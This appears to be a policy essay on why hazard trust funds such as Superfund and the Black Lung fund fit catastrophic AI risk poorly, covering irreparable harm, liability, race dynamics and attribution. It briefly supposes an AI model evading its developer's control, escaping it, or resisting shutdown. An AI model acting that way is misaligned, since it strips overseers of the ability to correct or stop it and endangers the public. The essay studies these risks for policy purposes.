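# Where hazard trust fund precedents fail for catastrophic AI risk

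## How hazard funds work and what they assume

A hazard fund is a pool of money that an industry pays into, by law or by agreement, to clean up or compensate for the harm it causes. Oil companies pay into funds for spills, and US coal companies pay into one for miners with black lung disease. The overview *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes how the Price-Anderson Act makes all owners of US nuclear reactors contribute when the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Legislators like such arrangements because victims can collect even when the firm that harmed them has gone bankrupt, and because the industry pays before taxpayers do.

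Since 2024, researchers and lawyers have proposed hazard funds for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An accident with such a model, or deliberate misuse of it, could do more damage than its developer could pay for. But a hazard fund may not help, because each existing fund relies on features of its own hazard that AI may lack.

### One turn of the cycle

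A government finances a hazard fund by charging the activity that creates the hazard, usually through a levy, which is a compulsory charge per unit of output such as a ton or a barrel. The money accumulates until harm occurs, for example when a tanker runs aground or a miner's lungs fail. Investigators or courts identify the cause, and the fund pays claims to restore the site or support the victim. New levies, and any money the government recovers from the responsible party, then refill the fund.

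The US Superfund, which pays for cleaning up contaminated land, has been through all of these steps and failed at one. Congress created it in 1980 in the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act. Much of the damage came before the charge, as industry had already contaminated thousands of sites over several decades, in some cases before any environmental regulation existed.

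The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) recounts that Congress taxed crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 basic chemicals. It chose those chemicals because manufacturers use them to make many others, so taxing a few inputs reaches most of the industry. By 1995, refiners and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel, and chemical makers paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton, depending on the substance. Larger corporations also paid 0.12 percent of a measure of taxable income above $2 million a year, whether or not they had ever handled hazardous substances.

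The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, tries to spend this tax money last. It first looks for the firms that produced or transported the waste and the site's owners and operators, and asks them to carry out and pay for the cleanup. If they refuse, the agency cleans up the site itself and sues them for the cost, under liability rules that can leave one firm with the bill for a whole site (EPA, 2025). In fiscal 2025 the agency's enforcement work secured about $982.9 million, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). That figure combines promises of future cleanup, repayments and bills for oversight, so not all of it is cash the agency has received.

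Polluters who settle can also pay into accounts that EPA reserves for their site. These accounts had about $3.7 billion available at the end of fiscal 2025, but more than half of the 1,343 sites on the national priority list have no such money. Where EPA can't find a liable polluter who can pay, it uses the taxes and money that Congress appropriates. The state usually pays 10 percent of the cost of a long-term cleanup that EPA funds.

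Cleanup can take a few months if it only means digging out or capping soil, or decades if pollution has spread through groundwater. It doesn't always remove all the waste, and every five years EPA reviews the sites where some remains. Still, by fiscal 2024 more than 1,000 Superfund sites were back in use.

Superfund's system for refilling its trust fund failed. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995, and by the end of fiscal 2003 the program had spent everything they had raised. For most of the next two decades, general tax revenue funded the program, so the public paid for sites that the industry was supposed to cover. Projects waited for funding, and EPA did not clear a backlog of 49 sites with unfunded construction work until fiscal 2022, after Congress had approved $3.5 billion in emergency money.

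Congress brought back the chemical taxes in July 2022 at double the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted yearly for inflation. Early revenue fell short of forecasts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president's budget request for fiscal 2025 put it at about $1.2 billion, roughly half of what the previous year's request had forecast. Receipts have since improved. The Office of Management and Budget's spending schedule for the fund, *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, lists $1.61 billion for fiscal 2025.

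### Firms that cannot pay

People have argued for a quarter century about whether these taxes are fair. A company owes them whether or not it has polluted, and one that has polluted may pay twice, first through the tax and again through a lawsuit. Supporters answer that some firms that look healthy now will be bankrupt before they are billed for cleanup, so the government should collect from them early.

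Firms may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they are liable for, so the part they cannot pay does not deter them. For example, a firm worth $10 billion might sell a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year in expected damage but save the firm only $5 million, so the firm would have no financial reason to buy it.

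Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI developers are judgment-proof to an extent, because in practice a firm can be held liable only up to the point of insolvency. A hazard fund addresses only part of this problem. It could pay victims some of the missing $90 billion, but a flat levy does not by itself change the firm's incentives, because the firm pays the same levy whether or not it buys the safety measure.

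### Five assumptions

The cycle works only if five things are true of the hazard.

1. The harm can be repaired. Money has to buy back something close to what the event destroyed, as it does when a crew replaces poisoned soil.
2. Someone can trace the harm to a cause. Ideally the cause is a particular firm. Failing that, it has to be an industry, and Superfund's taxes rest on exactly this fallback: Congress reasoned that petrochemicals and other commercial chemicals were common sources of contamination, and charged the whole trade.
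3. Past losses give a rate. When Congress doubled the chemical taxes in 2021, it had four decades of cleanup bills to look at.
4. The largest loss is within reach of the fund.
5. Someone solvent survives to pay, whether that is the culprit, the rest of the industry or the state.

Superfund comes closer to meeting the fourth assumption than its budget suggests, because cleanups can be delayed. EPA spreads its spending over hundreds of sites and many years, and starts fewer projects when money runs short. Delay harms the people living nearby, but it lets a fund with modest yearly income cover a very large total cost over time. A fund that faced one enormous loss in a single week could not spread out its spending this way.

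The third assumption already looks doubtful for AI. Trout expects loss records to be too sparse for events this rare, and thinks insurers would have to model how accidents happen instead of counting past ones. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. These estimates could give a fund a starting point, though they would depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the scenarios.

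As for the fifth, Superfund has kept working despite many insolvent polluters because a larger payer was always available. When a firm failed, taxes on the industry paid for its site, and when those taxes lapsed, the Treasury paid. Both payers were outside the damage. A spill of solvents in New Jersey does not impair the federal government's ability to raise money, but a sufficiently bad AI catastrophe might.

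### What counts as an AI catastrophe

State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, sets a threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable to developers and more than trivial, and it must involve a frontier model playing a material part in a single incident that either causes more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined or destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has reportedly used the same two numbers in a draft federal bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm on that scale.

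From here on, an AI catastrophe means a single event or linked series of events, caused or enabled by AI, with mass casualties (using California's figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured) or at least $1 billion in damage. This is slightly looser than California's statute because it includes linked events. A hacking campaign might hit hundreds of targets over several weeks, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that was one incident.

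SB 53 and the Anthropic draft both single out the same three main routes to such an event:

- In biological misuse, a model gives someone expert help in making or releasing a pathogen.
- In a cyberattack on infrastructure, people using AI, or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, disable systems such as power grids, hospitals or payment networks.
- In a loss of control, a model evades the control of its developer or user and causes harm that they cannot stop.

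The size of a loss matters to a fund at least as much as the route to it, and three size ranges call for different treatment. Existing hazard funds and insurers have some experience with losses of about $1 billion to $100 billion, at least toward the lower end. Even losses in this range could strain a fund, since $100 billion is about 62 years of Superfund tax receipts at the 2025 level.

A severe pandemic or the long failure of a national power grid could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in losses. Superfund's taxes would take more than 600 years to raise $1 trillion. Losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion are harder to classify. Trout, who favors compulsory insurance for developers, doubts that a liability cap (a legal limit on what a responsible party must pay) much above about $200 billion would make them more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them do less.

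The third category, irremediable harm, is defined by its permanence rather than its size. It is harm that no payment or cleanup can undo, such as mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. It can occur alongside the other two. For example, an engineered pandemic would leave hospital bills and lost wages that a fund could in principle pay, as well as deaths that it could not reverse.

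### Where things stand in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have a hazard fund for AI catastrophes as of early December 2026. Related measures are mostly American, and most are disclosure laws or proposals. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it does not create a fund for victims. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI, with independent evaluation and reporting.

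Other proposals address payment for harm more directly. Tsalidis (2026) drafted a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable without proof of fault, on the ground that such harm could exceed what any victim or company using the model could absorb or insure. Liability alone does not ensure that a developer can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, therefore proposes that frontier firms jointly cover the damages that one of them cannot pay.

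*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that AI developers would own and use to share one another's losses. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) starts from the view that traditional insurance cannot handle extreme AI risks, and recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

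*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported in September that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had refused to let the government serve as a liability shield for AI labs. "We cannot absolve you of responsibility," Bessent said.

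## Harms that money cannot repair

Holding a company responsible for an accident usually means making it pay afterward. The payment should put the victims back where they were, and the prospect of paying should make the company more careful. For ordinary property damage, a single sum does both. If a delivery truck wrecks a $30,000 car, $30,000 buys the owner another one. It is also the right amount to charge the trucking firm, which then has reason to buy any safety measure that costs less than the damage it prevents.

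When nobody can buy a replacement for what was lost, the right compensation for the victim is often less than the sum that would make the injurer careful enough. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the examples of a photo album lost in a fire, a disabling injury and a beach ruined by an oil spill. When irreparable harm occurs on the largest scale, payment can neither compensate the victims nor make the injurer careful enough.

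### Why people don't insure what they love most

In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, the economists Cook and Graham (1977) asked how much insurance a rational person would buy on something irreplaceable, such as good health or the life of a spouse or child. They assumed fair premiums, meaning that a policy costs exactly its expected payout. They showed that on those terms it can be rational for a cautious person to insure a car fully but buy little or no insurance on a child's life.

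Insurance moves money from the outcome in which a person keeps something to the outcome in which the person loses it. Write K(W) for the person's wellbeing with wealth W if the thing is kept, and L(W) for wellbeing with the same wealth if it is lost. Moving another dollar makes sense as long as the dollar would do more good after the loss than without it. The person therefore stops buying at the point where

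L′(wealth after the loss) = K′(wealth without the loss),

which means that one more dollar is worth the same in both outcomes. Nothing in this condition makes the person equally well off in both. With a car the two come to the same thing, because money can rebuild the old situation. With a child they don't, and the parent stops buying insurance while the loss would still be devastating.

Cook and Graham also distinguished two ways to price the thing itself. The ransom is the most a person would pay to avoid a loss that is otherwise certain, so it can't exceed what the person owns. The compensation is the least money that would leave the person as well off after the loss as before, and it may be infinite.

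This example uses one of the formulas in their appendix. A retired woman has $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing her husband this year. His death would cost her no income, but she would enjoy money less without him. At any level of wealth, an extra dollar would add only four-fifths as much to her wellbeing as it would while he was alive. (Her wellbeing is 5 ln W while he lives and 4 ln W afterward, where W is her wealth.) She would pay up to $90,000 to save him from certain death. If he died, she would need another $1.68 million on top of her $100,000 to be as well off as before.

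A fair policy that compensated her fully would cost about $13,900 for the year and pay out about $1.39 million. That would be a bad purchase, since she would pay only about $2,300 to remove the risk altogether. If she could make any fair bet, she would bet the other way, accepting about $20,000 less as a widow for about $200 more while her husband lives. Buying an annuity instead of life insurance has a similar effect. Her money should go to protection. She would gladly pay $1,000 for a medical checkup that halved his risk of dying, because halving it is worth about $1,150 to her.

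How little insurance she wants depends on the four-fifths. Under other formulas in the same appendix, a person would buy none, or would buy some once wealth is high enough. If her husband earned a wage, she would first insure the wage in full. Shavell likewise concludes that the best policy covers only the financial loss, provided that grief does not change what money is worth. The result about protection holds for anything irreplaceable that people value more as they grow richer. Cook and Graham proved that, in such cases, the right figure for judging safety measures lies above the ransom and below full compensation, and that the ransom exceeds the insurance the person would buy at fair rates. In the example the figure is about $229,000, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth roughly $2,290. A government that judged the value of safety by how much insurance people buy would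 spend too little on it.

Cook and Graham concluded that full compensation for deaths and serious injuries is inefficient because the settlements are "too high." Shavell proposes compensating victims for their financial loss and having the state collect a fine on top, so that the injurer pays for the whole harm. This would solve a problem courts already have. They tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, which come to little for a small child, who would not have earned for many years, or for someone long retired. The award may be adequate as insurance for the family, but it gives the injurer far too little reason to be careful. Likewise, if a hazard fund covers deaths but charges an industry only what it pays to claimants, the charge is too low to deter.

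### When nobody is left

Now suppose the event that kills the husband also kills the woman and everyone else. Money is worth nothing to her afterward, so the best insurance payout is zero, but protection is worth more to her than before. If her wellbeing is 5 ln W while she lives and zero once she is dead, she would pay up to about $10,900 to remove a 1 percent risk, nearly five times what she would have paid when only her husband was in danger. No sum could compensate her, yet she would still spend only a finite amount on safety. Adding up these amounts for everyone alive would give a value for preventing extinction, though it would leave out people not yet born.

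Fair insurance fails well before that point. Cook and Graham note in a footnote that it requires a large group of insurers whose combined wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs. This condition holds for a house fire but not for a collapse of the national power grid, which would reduce the value of the insurers' investments along with everything else. In an extinction, the insurers would die too, and the people at risk could be paid only in advance.

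When a fund or an insurer runs short, the government usually pays, as it did for Superfund. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, gives a financial reason, among others, why a state might want to act as insurer of last resort. A government can't credibly promise to refuse relief after a disaster, so it will end up paying, and it saves money by making the industry contribute beforehand. Trout adds in a footnote that this reason disappears for existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof against them too. A finance ministry that looks only at its own future bills would therefore have a reason to charge developers for a $50 billion accident but not for extinction, so the case for charging them for extinction risk has to rest on preventing the harm.

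The second purpose of payment, deterrence, fails for a similar reason. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, observes that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions more than any actual award does. But a company has no reason to expect liability for an event that would destroy the courts. A reader of AI Frontiers made the same objection to using court decisions or measurable events as triggers for catastrophe bonds, arguing that in the catastrophes that matter most, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry."

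It is tempting to answer that developers will be careful anyway, since they would die with everyone else. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear does not slow a race. In Tan's model two competitors are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything the human mind can. If the winner takes the whole prize, their expected payoffs are:

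- leader: sV − (1 − s)D − I
- follower: −(1 − s)D

Here s is the chance that the system is safe, V is the prize, D is each competitor's loss from ruin, and I is the leader's investment. The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/s, however large D is.

Suppose the investment is $100 billion, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each competitor $10 trillion. Leading is then better than following if the prize exceeds $111 billion. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds about $1.2 trillion, and for the two competitors together only if it exceeds about $2.3 trillion. Between $111 billion and $1.2 trillion, each would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy first.

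Tan's result rests on the strong assumption that a competitor who holds back faces the same chance of ruin from its rival's system. If holding back lowers the total risk, D no longer cancels, and fear of ruin gives competitors some reason to hold back. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model concerns the decision to start racing, while Tan's concerns a race already under way. Even so, Tan's result shows that a shared danger of death is no substitute for a penalty that falls only on the careless party.

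### Liability or rules in advance

If payment after the fact can't deter a company, the state can instead set safety requirements that the company must meet before it acts. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

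The companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts two of these into a formula. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, y the firm's assets and q the chance that it is sued. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only liability minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. A developer with $200 billion in assets that could cause $1 trillion in harm, and that has an even chance of being sued, will take as much care as if the harm were $100 billion. If q is zero, liability gives it no reason to take any care.

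The **knowledge** condition usually favors liability, because the company knows its product better than an official does and can decide which precautions are worth their cost. Weil thinks this is especially true of AI, since no one yet knows a set of rules that would make very capable systems safe. In Shavell's model, the main drawback of regulation is that a regulator has to apply much the same standard to firms that pose different risks. But part of liability's advantage is that a court can measure the harm that actually occurred, which would be impossible after an extinction. Companies may also misjudge their own risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists founders' overconfidence as one reason frontier developers may take too little care. In an extension of Shavell's model, a regulator who is better informed on some point can correct firms that underestimate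 the danger.

Trout examined whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could have. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising money from investors, but many of the startups could not. Trout therefore revised an earlier view and concluded that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem at that scale. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and thinks the race for market share influences them more. Inability to pay is still a problem for larger liabilities. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, for which the damages would bankrupt its developer.

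The chance of a lawsuit, q, should be close to one after a large accident with an obvious culprit. It falls when victims can't tell which system harmed them, and it reaches zero when, as Weil puts it, "no one is alive to sue or be sued."

Liability costs less to run than inspection when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors draw salaries every year. AI catastrophes should be rare, so this condition favors liability too. But the saving matters little when there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect and a catastrophe could cost trillions of dollars.

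In Shavell's model, liability alone is best when firms can pay in full and victims always sue. When either condition fails somewhat, it is best to combine liability with regulation. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. When firms' assets or the chance of suit are low enough, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing. An AI catastrophe that costs $10 billion calls for both liability and regulation. For one that costs several trillion dollars, liability is close to adding nothing, and for extinction it adds nothing.

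Weil disagrees with that last step and would extend liability to the largest risks by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been far worse. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that this would not work for dangers that don't cause smaller accidents first.

### What payment can still do

Most AI catastrophes that are easy to imagine would leave survivors, working courts and a solvent state. A cyberattack that closed hospitals and payment networks for a week would kill some patients, but it would also cause lost wages, ruined stock and families without an earner. These are financial losses that Cook and Graham's customers would insure in full. Such losses, at $1 billion to $100 billion, are a good reason to have a fund, which could support the children of the dead even though it could not compensate the dead themselves.

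A fund could handle nine out of ten AI catastrophes and still leave most of the harm uncovered. Weil states in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Nobody has the data to confirm this, but a hypothetical example shows how it could be true. If nine catastrophes cost $10 billion each and a tenth costs $1 trillion, a fund that covers only the first nine covers about 8 percent of the total damage.

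For losses in the trillions, money may do more good by containing the damage than by compensating for it. Superfund crews cap contaminated soil that they can't remove, and Japan still keeps people off some land around the Fukushima nuclear plant. These measures limit further harm without restoring what was lost. In an engineered pandemic, tests, vaccines and wages for people in isolation could prevent deaths that no later payment could reverse. A fund much too small to compensate everyone might still pay for the first weeks of such a response. It would need the power to spend as soon as officials declared an emergency, because if it had to wait for proven claims, the money would arrive after the outbreak had spread. Early spending is also necessary if an AI system escapes its developer's control, because money can help only while people can still isolate the system or shut it down, and the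 harm after that cannot be repaired.

A charge is useful against irreparable harm only if the developer faces it before the event. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. The firm could never pay the damages, but it can pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm. If the tax falls when the firm makes its plant safer, the firm has the right incentive even if no accident ever happens. Such a charge can work for all three sizes of catastrophe because it does not depend on anyone surviving to collect it. Fees on AI training runs would apply the same idea. Weil objects that the tax is hard to set because it is hard to know how much a particular decision by a developer adds to the risk, but concedes that any program to reduce AI risk has to estimate the risk somehow.

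Tan proposes a deposit instead. The developer would hand over a large sum before deployment and forfeit it for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Forfeiture must depend on the missing certificate, because the developer can then lose the money the day after release, while it is still alive to care. In Tan's equations, however, the leading developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, and a developer that expects to be dead in that case has no reason to care about the money.

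Tan and Trout both expect efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes to help somewhat in preventing the largest. Trout reasons that if survivable and existential disasters are correlated, precautions against the first should also reduce the second, and Tan traces both to the same failures of alignment. If they are right, even a fund that covers only losses of up to $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction, provided that each developer's payments depend on how safe its systems are. Weil thinks this is likely but not certain, because the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. For instance, a developer could filter out requests for help with fraud without learning whether its model would resist being shut down.

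Tan calculates that the deposit would have to equal twice the cost of global ruin to offset the race completely, and no company or government could post that much. A smaller deposit would delay deployment somewhat but leave the prize for winning unchanged, and Tan accepts that a developer might rationally forfeit the deposit to come first. Regulators who want to stop such a release would need the power to block it.

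## Compensating harms that cannot be traced to a cause

Before a hazard fund pays a victim, someone has to decide whether the industry caused the harm. This is easy when an oil tanker has run aground, but much harder when a retired miner can't breathe and the mine closed 20 years ago. The United States has compensated coal miners with lung disease since 1969, and it handles this uncertainty mainly by deciding in advance what counts as proof. Some harms from AI may be just as hard to trace, so the coal program is an obvious model for an AI fund.

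### How a miner gets paid

Breathing coal dust for years scars the lungs and causes black lung disease, which gets worse over time and has no cure. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) that the disease killed, or helped to kill, about 75,000 people from 1970 to 2016. It has been returning as miners cut through more rock to reach thinner seams of coal. In central Appalachia, as many as one in five miners show signs of it, the highest level in 25 years, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020).

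At first the government paid these miners out of general tax revenue. Congress set up the trust fund in 1977 to move the cost to the coal industry (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023, *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*). Individual companies are supposed to pay first, and the fund pays when they don't.

A miner applying to the Department of Labor has to show total disability, black lung disease that contributes substantially to it, and a link between the disease and coal mining. An examiner gets the miner's earnings record from the Social Security Administration and looks for a "responsible operator," generally the coal company that employed the miner last. If that company can't pay, the examiner turns to the one before it. If a miner spent 25 years at one company and the last three at another, the second company normally pays everything. This is hard on the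 second company, but the examiner never has to determine which company's dust caused the disease.

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays when the examiner can't find a responsible operator, when the operator can't or won't pay, or when the miner's last coal job ended before 1970. It also pays interim benefits while a company appeals. GAO found appeals in 40 percent of approved claims from 2013 to 2024, and a Labor Department official told GAO that these appeals generally come from companies. In fiscal 2025 the fund supported 8,939 beneficiaries and operators supported 6,767, according to the budget the White House (2026) sent to Congress.

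The search depends on old employment records, which can be hard to find. Alex Osif worked at Peabody Energy's mines in Arizona for 36 years and now helps other miners with their claims. He told the radio station KJZZ (2026) that he has trouble proving how long people worked at mines that closed a decade ago, and that the companies "packed up and took everything with them."

### Fifteen years underground

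Even a perfect employment record can't prove that mining caused a particular miner's illness. The Labor Department compensates miners for any chronic lung disease that arises from coal mining, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). But smoking causes most COPD. Szymendera and colleagues cite an estimate that cigarettes accounted for 79 percent of American COPD deaths between 1997 and 2001. If a retired miner also smoked, a doctor may be unable to say what mining contributed.

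Congress dealt with this through presumptions of causation, which treat a harm as caused by the industry once the claimant shows certain facts. A miner who has black lung disease and worked in coal mining for at least 10 years doesn't have to prove that the work caused it. Another presumption covers miners whose chest X-rays don't show the disease. If they worked for at least 15 years underground, or in similar conditions at a surface mine, and other evidence shows a totally disabling lung impairment, the Labor Department presumes that black lung disabled them. Whoever contests the claim must then show that the miner doesn't have the disease or that the impairment didn't come from mining.

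Suppose 100 retired miners have disabling lung disease, and researchers estimate that 40 of them would be healthy if they had never gone underground, but nobody can tell which 40. A court that asks whether mining was more likely than not the cause would reject all 100 claims, because each miner's chance is only 40 percent. If the law instead presumed that mining was the cause and allowed no rebuttal, all 100 would be paid, including 60 whom mining didn't disable. Congress had to choose between a rule that underpaid miners and one that overcharged coal companies.

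In 1981, when the fund was already in debt, Congress abolished the 15-year presumption for claims filed from 1982 onward and doubled the coal tax. The Affordable Care Act restored the presumption in 2010 for claims filed after January 1, 2005, that were pending on or after the day it became law. A miner who filed in 1990 therefore had to prove what the law would have presumed for a miner with the same lung condition and work history who filed in 1980 or 2011.

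The presumption doesn't make claims easy to win. The Labor Department approved about a third of them in fiscal 2019. Miners whose approved claims had closed by 2024 had typically proved 23 years of work, well over the minimum.

### A debt that outlives the coal

The tax began in 1978 at 50 cents a ton for coal from underground mines and 25 cents for coal from surface mines. Congress doubled both rates from 1982 and raised them to $1.10 and 55 cents in 1986, with a cap of 4.4 percent of the sale price. The rates fell back to their 1978 level in 2019 and again for nine months of 2022, after which Congress made the 1986 rates permanent. Those rates have not been adjusted for inflation, so their real value has fallen for 40 years.

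The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, as GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2024) notes, and by the end of fiscal 2008 it owed $10.4 billion. Congress then forgave part of the debt and refinanced the rest, planning for the fund to pay it off by 2040. A year later the fund owed $6.2 billion. The plan failed because companies mined less coal than forecasters expected. The fund owed $5.2 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, and the White House expects it to owe $5.8 billion by the end of fiscal 2027.

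The fund's accounts for fiscal 2025 show how old debt can swallow a levy:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Coal tax receipts | 243 |
| Benefits | 93 |
| Administration | 89 |
| Interest | 261 |

Without the interest, the fund would have had about $61 million left over. It had to borrow to cover 90 percent of that year's interest and bond repayments, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Coal tax receipts may fall to $179 million by fiscal 2027, too little to cover even benefits and administration. People who mined coal in the 1990s are still falling ill, and a much smaller industry has to pay their benefits.

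In 2019 testimony carried by Tax Notes, GAO calculated that the debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050. That figure is probably too high now, because the lower tax rates were in force in 2019 and the higher rates are now permanent. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats still cited it in December 2025.

The debt does not come from generous benefits. The whole program paid just over $153 million to about 22,500 miners, survivors and dependents in fiscal 2025. A single miner gets $793 a month in 2026, about a quarter of what one adult needs to live in Pike County, Kentucky, according to figures in the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report March 2026* (2026).

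The long delay between the dust and the disease also gives companies time to go bankrupt. Mine operators have to buy insurance for black lung claims or, with the Labor Department's permission, insure themselves and post collateral. GAO looked at eight coal companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016. Two had bought insurance, and their insurers had to go on paying. Three of the six that insured themselves left the fund with an estimated $865 million in benefits to pay, against $27.4 million in collateral:

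| Company | Collateral | Estimated cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million |

Seven months earlier the Labor Department had put the cost at no more than $325 million. It raised the estimate because it was approving more claims, medical care had become more expensive, and the earlier figure had left out Patriot's future claims. In 2023 the department proposed requiring self-insured companies to post collateral worth 120 percent of their expected liabilities. Buying insurance would solve only part of the problem. Insurers told GAO that they struggle to price black lung coverage because the disease takes so long to appear, Congress keeps changing who qualifies, and miners can refile claims indefinitely.

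### Why coal could use a presumption

The fund's finances are poor, but its method for deciding who gets paid has lasted for decades. That method relies on easily overlooked facts about coal mining.

Black lung is a recognizable disease. It often shows up on an X-ray, and when it doesn't, a breathing test can at least show that the lungs are failing. The Social Security Administration, which has no stake in the claim, keeps the most important part of the exposure record. The coal industry is also easy to tax. Americans burned about 546 million tons of coal in 2021 and imported only about 5 million, so a levy on domestic producers reached nearly everyone responsible.

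The government can also count the claimants, partly because Congress excluded many people from eligibility. Railroad and power plant workers who breathe coal dust can't claim, nor can people who live beside a mine or fell ill from washing a miner's clothes. The number of beneficiaries has fallen from about 174,000 in 1982 as coal employment shrank and older miners died.

The errors are tolerable because the claims are numerous and small. Wrongly paying one miner under the presumption costs the industry about $9,500 a year plus medical care. Over thousands of claims, these mistakes partly offset the cases in which miners disabled by dust fail to qualify. The total paid may be roughly right even if nobody knows which decisions were wrong.

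The Vaccine Injury Table, which Congress created in 1986, relies on timing instead of years of exposure. For each vaccine, it lists injuries and the period in which their symptoms must begin. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the government presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the evidence points to something else. A trust fund pays the claim from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People whose injuries aren't on the table, or began too late, can still claim but have to prove the cause. Clinics record the date and maker of each dose, and researchers can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones to see which injuries belong on the list. For AI, it would be hard to find a date of exposure or an unexposed group.

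### Cyberattacks with borrowed models

Suppose criminals attack hospitals with AI agents, using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to a commercial model. Their methods are familiar, but AI lets them work faster and at lower cost.

Victims of AI-enabled cyberattacks have nothing like an X-ray to prove the cause. A hospital whose files are encrypted sees the same ransom note whether or not AI made the attack possible. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks on hospitals in a year without AI, and 120 with it. If a fund presumed that AI caused all 120, developers would pay for 100 attacks that would have happened anyway. The fund could instead pay each hospital a sixth of its loss, which would make the industry's total bill about right but leave every hospital to cover most of the damage.

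This averaging doesn't work for a catastrophe. If one attack on a power grid does $60 billion in damage, a presumption about its cause will be right or wrong for the whole sum, and there may be no second attack for decades to offset an error.

The exposure record is also poor. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone who downloads those files can use the model on a private computer without the developer having any record of that use. When access is resold, the developer may have a log of every request, but under the name of the reseller or a stolen account. An attacker can also use one model to find a flaw, another to write code to exploit it, and a third to draft emails that trick employees into giving the attacker access.

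A rule like coal's, which charges the last employer, could in principle settle which developer pays. But miners don't choose their last employer to influence who pays their benefits. If developers know that the maker of the last model used must pay, they will argue about which step was last, and an attacker could complete an attack with an open model from a foreign company that the fund can't charge. Market-share liability, which divides a bill by each company's sales, would not solve this problem either, because a court must first know that the industry caused the harm.

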